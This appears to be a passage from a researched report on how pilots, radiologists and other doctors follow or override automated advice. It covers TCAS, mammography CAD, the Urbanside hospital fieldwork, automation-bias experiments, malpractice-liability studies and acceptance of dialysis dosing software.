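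Pilots also have a reason to obey TCAS even if its instructions are no better than the controller's. Two crews need to follow the same source of instructions, just as drivers need to keep to the same side of the road. In the last few seconds, TCAS is the better source because it can direct both crews at once. A pilot who overrides it, even for a sensible reason, makes the other crew's advisory less safe. The BFU concluded that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide comply with it.

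This argument does not cover encounters in which only one plane receives an advisory, which made up 84 percent of those in the radar study. In these, the other plane either had no TCAS or did not need to maneuver. The reasons to obey are then the shortage of time and the pilot's poor view of the danger.

The rule mostly shifts human judgment to the people who design and test the software. For example, the designers set the conditions for reversing an advisory to prevent frequent reversals, so that pilots would keep trusting the system. At Überlingen, those conditions meant that TCAS did not reverse its advisory for the Boeing's crew to descend, even though the Tupolev was descending too.

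## Radiologists: why one department used the AI and two overruled it

For more than 25 years, American radiologists have had software that helps them read medical images, first rule-based and later AI. Unlike airline pilots, who must follow TCAS, they have been free to ignore it. Researchers have also observed three departments of a single hospital using similar tools in different ways, which makes it possible to compare colleagues who share an employer and a profession.

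### How payment spread software that radiologists dismissed

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, searches a mammogram (an x-ray of the breast) for suspicious areas and marks them. The radiologist decides whether any mark justifies calling the woman back for more tests. The Food and Drug Administration approved CAD for mammography in 1998, but three years later radiologists were using it on fewer than 5 percent of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

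The timing suggests that payment drove the spread of CAD, although clinics were also replacing film with digital images, which made it easier to add. Medicare paid about $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, whether or not the marks changed the radiologist's mind. Nationally, CAD cost over $400 million a year.

Early adopters did respond to the marks. At seven facilities that introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, the share of women called back rose from 10.1 to 13.2 percent, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Yet radiologists found cancer at almost the same rate, 4.15 per 1,000 before and 4.20 after. Only 156 women screened with CAD at these facilities had cancer, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

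Lehman's group analyzed a far larger set of data, 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists had used CAD on about four-fifths of the mammograms. The group then used cancer registries to find out which women had cancer within a year.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that radiologists caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
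| Share of women without cancer whom they cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Share of women called back | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences was statistically reliable. Radiologists using CAD did find slightly more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer confined to the milk ducts, but they did not find invasive cancer more often. The study was not randomized, so clinics may have used CAD on harder cases. But the women in the two groups were similar in age and breast density, and the analysis adjusted for several other differences.

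By this period CAD no longer seemed to increase callbacks, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss most of its marks. This is only a plausible explanation, since the early and later studies covered different clinics and versions of the software. But radiologists had good reason to dismiss the marks. On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues considered, CAD would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day would see 200 to 400 false marks a day and catch one extra cancer every ten working days. Spending ten seconds on each false mark would take about 33 to 67 minutes a day.

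Readers who dismiss CAD's marks may still be influenced by their absence. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3 percent of cancers with it and 89.6 percent without it. Lehman's group urges caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. The group also cites an earlier experiment that found omission errors, with radiologists less likely to judge certain visible abnormalities suspicious if CAD had left them unmarked.

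In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the 2015 results, Fenton urged Congress to stop paying for the software. He wanted large studies to prove the real-world value of new medical technologies before society invested heavily in them. A senior radiologist who advised on *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with CAD and might distrust AI as a result.

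### Three departments at Urbanside

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina describe fieldwork in a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases, and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists often taught as they worked, so they explained much of their reasoning aloud.

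The breast, chest and children's departments each had an AI tool based on neural networks. In published tests, all three had performed about as well as radiologists. None gave reasons for its results. Radiologists in every department formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's, and in most cases the two differed.

| | Chest | Breast | Children's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find possible lung cancers on CT scans | Find possible breast cancers on mammograms | Estimate the age of a child's bones from a hand x-ray |
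| Main difficulty | Finding every suspicious spot | Deciding whether an abnormality is malignant | Few difficulties |
| AI's output | Circles around suspicious spots | Shapes over suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| Evidence for checking it | Many image slices, adjustable contrast, older scans | Several views, older mammograms, medical records | The same x-ray and a textbook |
| Usual response to disagreement | Investigate, then accept or reject | Glance, then dismiss | Look again, then keep the first answer |

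Chest radiologists were looking for nodules, small growths that appear as white dots on a CT scan and may be cancerous. Blood vessels and bits of bone can look similar. When the AI circled a dot they had passed over, they zoomed in and scrolled through the neighboring slices. A dot that continues from slice to slice is probably a vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule. They also changed the contrast, and they checked older scans to see whether the dot had grown.

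One radiologist who investigated three unexpected circles in this way rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another recognized two circled spots as normal parts of the bones and rejected both. When a technical fault stopped the AI from loading, a third messaged and then called the technician, and reluctantly finished the case without it.

Breast radiologists each read images from more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes per patient. Their AI frequently marked areas they had already judged to be harmless scars or calcium deposits. They usually gave these a quick look and moved on. "I blow so many things off," one said. They also didn't drop a concern of their own just because the AI hadn't marked the area. One admitted that the tool detected tiny calcium deposits better than she did, but said it also picked up many that didn't matter.

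In at least one case the AI may have been right. A radiologist called a woman back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague who examined the new images judged it benign. Lebovitz's team could not follow patients long enough to know which reading was correct. Even if the AI was right, calling back some healthy women is an accepted downside of catching cancers early.

The children's radiologists had been enthusiastic about their tool because estimating bone age mostly means comparing an x-ray with pictures in a textbook. Doctors use the result when considering growth hormone treatment. In published tests, the tool and specialists had agreed in more than 95 percent of cases on whether a child's bone age was normal. But at Urbanside, where the tool's estimate appeared automatically in the draft report, radiologists roughly agreed with it only about a third of the time.

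One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between eight and nine years, but the AI's estimate was close to ten. She checked the x-ray and the textbook again, found nothing new in either, and kept her answer. She and her colleagues wondered whether the AI was giving weight to the wrist bones, which they trusted less than the fingers, but they had no way to find out.

### Engaged and unengaged use

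Lebovitz and colleagues call what the chest radiologists did "engaged augmentation". An engaged user investigates the AI's result, compares it with their own reasoning, and is willing to change their mind. They may end up accepting the result, rejecting it, or combining it with their own view. The radiologist who rejected two circles after recognizing bone was therefore as engaged as the one who accepted two nodules.

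Unengaged use means accepting or ignoring the AI's results without much thought. The diagnosis then reflects only the radiologist's judgment or only the AI's, rather than the combination the hospital hoped for when it bought the tool.

The article goes further and argues that unengaged use is essentially automation. This describes blanket acceptance well, but a radiologist who ignores the software is still making the whole diagnosis. When something goes wrong, a hospital whose staff accept everything needs more human judgment, while one whose staff ignore everything may only need a better tool.

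The researchers did not measure whether the chest department's diagnoses became more accurate, and they acknowledge that engaged professionals who often endorse the AI may reproduce its errors. If the breast tool produced nearly as many false marks as older CAD, dismissing them quickly could have been a sensible use of three minutes.

### An earlier account of the same fieldwork

*Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier paper from the same hospital, makes the contrast between departments less clear. It covers 34 radiologists and over 500 diagnoses, about a third of them made with AI, and reports that chest radiologists, like breast radiologists, rarely made meaningful changes after seeing the AI's results. By contrast, the 2022 article states that chest radiologists regularly updated their opinions.

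The later article draws on more observation, which may have changed the findings. It also counts careful rejection as a way of taking the AI into account, so a radiologist could engage with the AI and still change few diagnoses. Neither publication gives the share of chest diagnoses that changed. The evidence that chest radiologists investigated the AI's results more thoroughly is therefore better than the evidence that they followed them more often.

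The two accounts also differ on seniority. The 2022 article says senior and junior radiologists used the tools similarly. According to the 2019 paper, some senior radiologists used the cancer-detection tools less consistently and attentively, while trainees relied on them more. One senior breast radiologist admitted sometimes skipping the AI when in a rush, and said there was no need for software to show what cancer looks like. The samples may explain the difference, because the earlier paper included eight residents, who were still in basic specialist training, while the later one covered only licensed doctors and senior fellows.

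The 2019 paper also reports that radiologists corrected the AI's bone age estimate in more than 68 percent of cases, by anything from one month to two and a half years. Many of these corrections may have made no difference to the diagnosis, so the high rate does not necessarily mean that the department had rejected the tool. In one case, the radiologist changed the AI's estimate from 17 years and 4 months to 19 years, although both counted as normal for that patient. Radiologists had also learned to report bone age in whole years, so some of the corrections may have been little more than rounding.

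The tool influenced some of them anyway. One radiologist said she had been giving her own estimates in years and months "since the AI started doing it." An override rate would miss this effect because she had changed how she made her estimates before seeing any particular recommendation.

### Seniority and planted errors

Experiments can show whether senior radiologists are better at spotting bad advice or just more inclined to reject all of it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran the experiment described earlier, which used staged advice on mammograms, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that guides what a doctor does next. The first ten suggestions were all correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that this was meant to establish the supposed AI's credibility before the next 40, some of which were wrong.

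| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Rough accuracy over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the two published rates, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70 percent, and only the very experienced group beat that, by a negligible margin.

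The most senior readers followed good advice about as often as everyone else, but when the advice was bad, they were about twice as likely as the others to get the answer right. This suggests better judgment rather than a general distrust of machines. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the system when it wrongly suggested a more serious category.

Even so, readers with an average of more than 15 years' experience got most of the cases wrong where the AI gave bad advice. Thomas Dratsch, the lead author, called this surprising in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

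The experiment did not test how the radiologists performed without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult whatever the system suggested, so the table cannot show how much the bad advice reduced accuracy. The very experienced group also had only five members.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent. It fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent for very experienced ones. Each group contributed only 30 ratings in each condition, so the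 lack of change among very experienced readers may be partly luck, but the trend with experience matches the mammogram results.

These experiments make the dismissiveness of Urbanside's senior radiologists look more reasonable, since experienced readers seem to need the AI's help less and recognize its errors more often. But experienced readers who skip the AI because the queue is long cannot use their skill to judge its advice.

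### When current AI misses a cancer

Most planted errors are false alarms or wrong categories. A more recent pilot study, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, also examined cases in which a commercial AI product misses a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The final test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers the AI had missed.

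The median reader's detection rate for those 14 cancers fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. With AI, readers fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. Such small changes probably can't explain the whole drop. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

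More surprisingly, readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the cancer-free cases in which the AI had marked something, up from 21 percent without AI. If they had simply deferred to the marks, the share should have fallen. One explanation is that the product gave each marked area a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. For example, six of the ten readers would have called back one healthy woman without AI, but only two would have done so after seeing that the marks on her mammogram scored 35 and 10.

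Dratsch has suggested showing the system's confidence to guard against automation bias. Chen's results are consistent with the idea that this helps when the AI raises a low-confidence false alarm. But it doesn't help when the AI misses a cancer, because no score appears beside an unmarked cancer.

Urbanside's breast radiologists were confident that an unmarked image would not change their minds. Chen's results give some reason to doubt this, but the situations were different because Urbanside's radiologists formed an opinion before they opened the AI's results. Chen's test set also exaggerated the problem by design. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, and two-thirds of the cases were cancers, whereas radiologists find about four or five cancers per 1,000 women in ordinary screening.

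*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies from several countries, warns of automation bias and algorithm aversion. It notes that recent studies cast doubt on the hope that radiologists and AI will reliably catch each other's errors.

Results from real caseloads have been more encouraging. PRAIM, a 2025 study of Germany's breast screening program, covered more than 460,000 women. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and they did not call back more women. The radiologists chose when to use AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the analysis could not fully adjust for.

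The German software also took up less of the radiologist's attention than CAD had. It labeled some examinations as normal, and it issued an alert when a radiologist was about to clear one it had rated highly suspicious. A radiologist who gets a rare alert about a serious disagreement has a much better reason to investigate than one who gets several marks on every patient.

### Does using AI erode skill?

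To override the AI correctly, a radiologist must be able to see that it is wrong. If regular use of AI weakens that ability, experienced radiologists could lose some of the advantage they showed in the experiments, even if their profession encourages them to challenge the AI.

Lebovitz's team worry that unexplained results deprive professionals of chances to learn. A radiologist who disagrees with a colleague can ask for the colleague's reasons and may find a mistake in their own thinking, but the tools at Urbanside could not explain their results. Trainees may be at greater risk because they start with less skill. In an editorial on Chen's study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna called for particular care in preparing residents and for research on how automation bias affects learning.

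The most direct evidence comes from another specialty. In 2025, researchers reported on four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. They compared only procedures that experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. The share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

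This is a worrying drop for such a short period. But the study compared different patients at different times, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of it. Spotting growths on a moving video also differs from studying a still image, so radiologists might lose skill more slowly or not at all.

At Urbanside, one senior chest radiologist had worked at a hospital without the AI and described going without it as "the worst thing ever". That shows how much the radiologist valued the tool, but not whether they had become worse at finding nodules alone. A hospital could find out by regularly giving its staff test cases without AI and tracking their scores. These tests would be most useful in departments like chest imaging, where radiologists look forward to the AI's help. Breast radiologists who ignored their tool would need them less, because they were still practicing on every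 case.

### Training, time or the tool?

The three departments were in the same hospital. Their radiologists had at least six years of specialist education after medical school, and Lebovitz's team found similar, generally positive attitudes to new technology in all three. The general culture of radiology therefore cannot explain why only one department investigated the AI's results.

Each department may still have had its own habits. The breast radiologists had seen years of unhelpful marks. The vendor had updated the product many times, but by 2019 nobody seemed to be asking whether the latest version was better. Their low opinion was a shared professional belief, but they had formed it through experience with the product. Teaching them to be more open to AI would probably have achieved little unless the marks had also improved.

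Time pressure probably discourages investigation, but it doesn't fully explain which department investigated. It fits the breast department best, where investigating a mark would add perhaps a minute or two to a case that gets less than three minutes in total. Chest radiologists also had heavy workloads but made the time. Children's radiologists handled only seven or eight bone ages a day among 40 to 50 other cases, and still did little more than look at the x-ray again.

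The lack of explanations cannot account for the difference either, since none of the three tools provided them. Whether radiologists could check the result themselves mattered more. A circle on a CT scan shows the radiologist where to look, and the scan usually contains enough information to confirm or reject the finding, whereas an estimate of 11 years and 8 months doesn't identify any particular feature to check.

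The chest tool also helped radiologists with the task they found hardest, which was making sure they didn't overlook a nodule. Breast radiologists worried more about whether an abnormality was malignant, and a mark alone gave them little help with that. The children's radiologists had few doubts until the AI disagreed with them.

Lebovitz's team suggests similar factors: how much the tool reduces uncertainty, how much time people have, and how much other evidence they can consult. The chest department had an advantage on at least two of these, and three departments are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

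Better explanations might have helped the children's department. The researchers learned that the bone-age software could produce maps showing which areas of an x-ray most influenced its estimate, but Urbanside had not installed this feature. With a map, the radiologists could at least have answered their question about the wrist bones.

But explanations can make bad advice more convincing. The simulated system in Dratsch's experiment displayed a heat map with its results, as images in the RSNA release show, and most readers still followed the wrong suggestions. Those readers had to choose a category, and a highlighted area cannot prove that a category is right or wrong. An explanation is most useful when it points to something the radiologist can check.

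Experience probably matters more for recognizing a wrong recommendation than for deciding whether to investigate a recommendation at all. In the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, senior readers resisted false advice better, and a hospital cannot easily get the same benefit by redesigning the screen. But all three departments at Urbanside had experienced radiologists, and they still did not investigate the AI's results where they had little time or nothing new to examine. A hospital could test these explanations by changing one condition at a time, for example by switching on the bone-age maps while keeping the same staff and workload.

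## What lawsuits, colleagues and habit reward in doctors

Radiologists are free to ignore their software, but if they miss a cancer that it marked, they could have to defend that decision in court. In experiments, mock jurors blame doctors more for overriding correct AI advice than for following wrong advice. Clinicians in experiments also think less of a colleague who relies on AI. These experiments don't establish that either pressure changes how doctors treat patients. In many real decisions at kidney clinics, doctors were far more likely to accept advice that matched clear guidelines or left the patient's dose unchanged.

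### Who gets the blame

When a doctor follows a correct AI recommendation or overrides a wrong one, the patient usually does well and nobody sues. Following a wrong recommendation or overriding a correct one can lead to a malpractice suit. Members of the public judged doctors in both of these situations in Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) and in a study of radiologists described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

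| Doctor | AI | Usual result | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Right | Patient does well | Nobody |
| Follows | Wrong | Patient is harmed | The doctor, but less. Decision rated 5.1 to 5.8 out of 7 for reasonableness (Tobia and colleagues); 50% of mock jurors against a radiologist who missed the same bleed as the AI (Brown University) |
| Overrides | Right | Patient is harmed | The doctor, and more. Decision rated 3.9 to 4.6 (Tobia and colleagues); nearly 75% against a radiologist who missed a bleed the AI had found (Brown University) |
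| Overrides | Wrong | Patient does well | Nobody, though the doctor may get little credit |

Courts see only cases where following or overriding an AI recommendation went badly. A hospital therefore can't learn from lawsuits whether its doctors override too often, because patients who benefited from an override have no reason to sue.

### The chemotherapy dose

Before these experiments, legal scholars had warned that the law might discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. Courts have traditionally compared a doctor's treatment with what other doctors normally do. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes scholars who concluded that the safest way to use medical AI was "as a confirmatory tool".

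In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues gave American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an approved system, Oncology-AI, which recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Each of the 1,356 participants in the analysis read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

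For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts, and the doctors stood in for those experts.

| Who rated the decision | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
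|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, choosing the dose the AI recommended raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whether or not that dose was standard. Choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whatever the AI recommended. The scholars were right that a doctor is safest giving standard care that the AI recommends. But a doctor who rejected the AI's unusual advice and gave the standard dose was rated lower than one who followed the unusual advice, so standard care was not a reliable defense.

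Tacconelli and colleagues report that the American result replicated. The four ratings came out in the same order, but the effect of the AI's agreement was 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. Americans may have become less impressed by AI in the three years between the studies, although small changes to the question and to the rules for excluding participants could also have contributed. Among German adults, the AI's agreement made almost no difference to the rating of the unusual dose.

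The German doctors were more lenient than the public. They rated a doctor who accepted the AI's unusual advice as highly as one who accepted its standard advice. If court-appointed experts think similarly, German doctors have little legal reason to avoid unusual advice from an approved system.

### The bleed that the AI found

Michael Bernstein of Brown University led the radiology study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public judged lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other the radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

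In the brain case, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the story included no AI. Half did so when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. Bernstein calls this increase an "AI penalty".

Learning about the AI's errors made participants more sympathetic to the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often it wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That doesn't explain this result well, because the radiologist and the AI had agreed. Participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed must have been hard to see if a generally reliable system missed it.

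Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study that the same group published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent said the radiologist had failed in their duty to the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning.

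The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, and the radiologist who looked twice was wrong both times, so participants apparently gave credit for evidence of care. The Urbanside radiologists also did an independent first reading, so here the legal incentive may favor a good habit. But the habit takes time, and a hospital could record two readings without making sure that either was careful.

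### Would a real jury agree?

Researchers have few verdicts to check these answers against. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they relied on simulations because there were not yet enough real negligence cases involving medical AI. Most malpractice suits settle privately, and the rest can take years. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* describes the legal questions about AI in radiology as largely unanswered.

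The people in these experiments read a short story and answered alone, while real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers for both sides and discuss the case before deciding. In the chemotherapy studies, the only issue was whether the decision was reasonable, but the two sides in a real trial often also dispute whether it caused the harm. An expert witness who explained the AI's false alarm rate might greatly reduce the penalty for ignoring the AI.

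About a third of the people who completed the 2020 survey failed its comprehension checks. Tobia and colleagues excluded them, but got similar results with them included. That is reassuring, because a court cannot exclude confused jurors as easily.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Two research groups, using different medical cases, found that people judge a doctor more harshly for overriding correct advice, but this doesn't mean that 75 percent of real juries would find against such a radiologist. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal's news service, notes that the two-reading study cannot predict real outcomes and that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses something.

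The answers could still matter outside the courtroom. Lawyers decide what a case is worth partly by guessing what a jury would do, and insurers and hospitals may consider the same guess when they write their policies.

### What colleagues think

In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues tested how clinicians react to a doctor's use of generative AI (software like ChatGPT). In August and September 2024, they showed 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, most of them physicians, a story about a doctor who recommends a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The drug was the same in every version, but the doctor either used no AI, used generative AI as the main tool for the decision, or used it to check the decision.

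| Average rating of the doctor | No AI | AI as a check | AI as the main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the patient's experience (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

The score for clinical skill averaged the answers to two questions, one of which asked whether the drug was appropriate. Because those answers were closely related, the mention of AI probably made clinicians think less of the prescription as well as the doctor. Yet the same clinicians rated generative AI as moderately useful for accuracy, at 4.30 out of 7, and a version customized for their own hospital at 4.96.

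Yang and colleagues emailed about 4,000 clinicians, but only around 7 percent finished the survey, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond. The story involved a routine decision that most doctors would expect a colleague to make without help. Attitudes may also have changed since 2024 as more doctors have used these tools. Still, the differences are large, and a doctor's reputation affects which patients other doctors refer to them.

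A doctor who wants colleagues' respect has a reason not to use AI, or at least not to mention it. But once an official system has put its advice in the patient's record, fear of a lawsuit can give the doctor a reason to follow it.

The German doctors also gave higher ratings to a colleague who accepted the AI's advice, so this is not simply a disagreement between doctors and the public. The experiments tested different things. In the German story, the hospital had already adopted an approved system and every doctor consulted it. In the Johns Hopkins story, some doctors used AI and others did not. Medical culture may therefore discourage doctors both from asking an AI for help and from rejecting its answer.

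Forming an opinion first and then checking it with AI seems the best compromise. Mock jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who worked this way. Colleagues penalized this approach less than using AI as the main tool, though they still preferred a doctor who used no AI.

### What kidney doctors did with real advice

Surveys and stories cannot establish what doctors do with their own patients. Preti's 2026 doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare Organizations*, used records from a company that makes dialysis products and runs dialysis clinics. Dialysis patients often develop anemia, a shortage of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Doctors treat it with drugs that prompt the body to make red blood cells. Too low a dose leaves patients exhausted, while too high a dose raises the risk of death and other serious harm.

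The company's software includes a neural network trained on more than 900,000 prescriptions. After each monthly blood test, the network predicts how the patient's hemoglobin would respond to various doses. A second program scores the doses, mainly by how well the predicted hemoglobin stays within the guidelines' target of 10 to 12 grams per deciliter, and recommends the best one. The doctor can accept or reject the recommendation, or ignore it until the next one arrives.

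Preti analyzed only 584,379 of the database's roughly 1.59 million records. The largest group of excluded records came from user accounts with more than 200 recommendations a month, which several doctors had probably shared. The remaining records cover 1,066 doctors and 26,814 patients at 170 clinics in eight European countries. Four-fifths of these records come from Portugal and Spain.

Doctors accepted 55.3 percent of the recommendations, rejected 41.4 percent and ignored 3.2 percent. The average dose they prescribed was only about 2 percent higher than the average recommendation, so many of their changes must have been small or have canceled each other out.

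Guidelines strongly affected whether doctors accepted the software's advice. When hemoglobin was clearly above the target, the software nearly always advised withholding the drug, as the guidelines do, and doctors accepted more than 90 percent of its recommendations. When hemoglobin was below 12 grams per deciliter, where doctors have more discretion, they accepted fewer than half. In a statistical model that adjusted for the doctor, patient and clinic, advice to withhold the drug above the target was 23 percentage points more likely to be accepted than advice to give it within the target.

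Preti interprets this as the influence of professional norms, which give doctors a justification if something goes wrong. But guidelines also summarize medical evidence, so a doctor who never thought about blame might behave the same way. The theory also fits poorly with the finding that doctors were about as likely to accept advice to give the drug to patients above the target, which goes against the guidelines, as to patients within it. They did strongly resist advice to withhold it from patients below the target, but such advice came up only 222 times.

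Habit had an even larger effect. Doctors were 30 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation that kept the previous dose than one that changed it. Many doctors may have planned to keep the same dose anyway, so this is better evidence that they were reluctant to change a dose on the software's recommendation than that they deferred to it.

The doctors' habits did give way to a clear medical reason. Where the guidelines left room for judgment, doctors were 41 points less likely to accept advice to raise the dose than advice to maintain it if the patient was already within the target. For patients below the target, the gap was only about 8 points.

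The clinic where a doctor worked accounted for 20 percent of the variation in acceptance, compared with 9 percent for the individual doctor and 16 percent for the patient. The clinics belonged to one company and used the same software, which had no major updates during the study period, so its design cannot explain why they differed. Local culture might explain the differences, but so might written protocols, a manager's preferences or staffing, which the study did not measure.

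The data don't show whether doctors were right to reject the 242,156 recommendations they did. Preti treats rejection as algorithm aversion, which assumes that the software's dose was better than the doctor's. Earlier studies had linked use of the software to better results for patients, so many of its recommendations were probably good, but the rejected ones may not have been.

### Does fear of a lawsuit change treatment?

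Doctors say they worry about being sued. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked, "How do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Others feared being blamed if they disagreed with a tool that predicts suicide risk and the patient then died.

Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the consequences of being wrong are too severe for them. Patients would then undergo unnecessary scans and tests, and everyone would pay more for health care. The prediction is plausible, but the group's experiments measured what jurors think, not how radiologists behave.

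The kidney records don't settle the question either. If the law had a strong influence, acceptance should vary from country to country. Differences between countries accounted for about 10 percent of the variation, but with only eight countries the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 15 percent. It would also combine the effects of law, medical training and health systems. The high rate of rejection suggests that any fear of overriding the software was not overwhelming. A better test would follow the same doctors before and after a change in liability law or in their insurer's rules on AI.

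### Expecting doctors to know when the AI is right

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue in a *JAMA Health Forum* article, which Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) summarizes, that hospitals and the law make nearly impossible demands of doctors. Doctors must use AI to reduce errors while taking responsibility for deciding when to trust it, yet they can seldom see how the software reached its advice. The article describes their complaint as "Sometimes it's right and sometimes it's wrong, and I don't know when or why."

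Patil, an organizational psychologist, says in Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI* that doctors have no control over which systems their hospital buys. People tend to credit doctors with extraordinary abilities and hold them to unrealistic standards. The article cites research that found the public considers the doctor more liable for harm involving AI than the hospital, software company or regulator.

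The mock-juror results support the claim that doctors can be blamed, though not equally, whichever way they decide. The prediction that constant second-guessing will lead to burnout and more medical errors has less support. Patil acknowledges that it comes from general research on performance anxiety and that the group is "extrapolating" to doctors.

The three want hospitals to take on more of the burden. Hospitals could give doctors checklists for evaluating AI advice, track what happens to patients afterward, and tell doctors where the AI has and has not proved useful. Doctors could also practice with the software on simulated patients, where a mistake harms nobody.

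Feedback is probably the most important of these. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment that prompted doctors to consider how much to trust an AI's list of possible diagnoses. The doctors' accuracy did not improve, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30 percent. They were given no information or warning that they were trusting it too much. A hospital that merely reminds doctors to use their judgment should expect a similar result.

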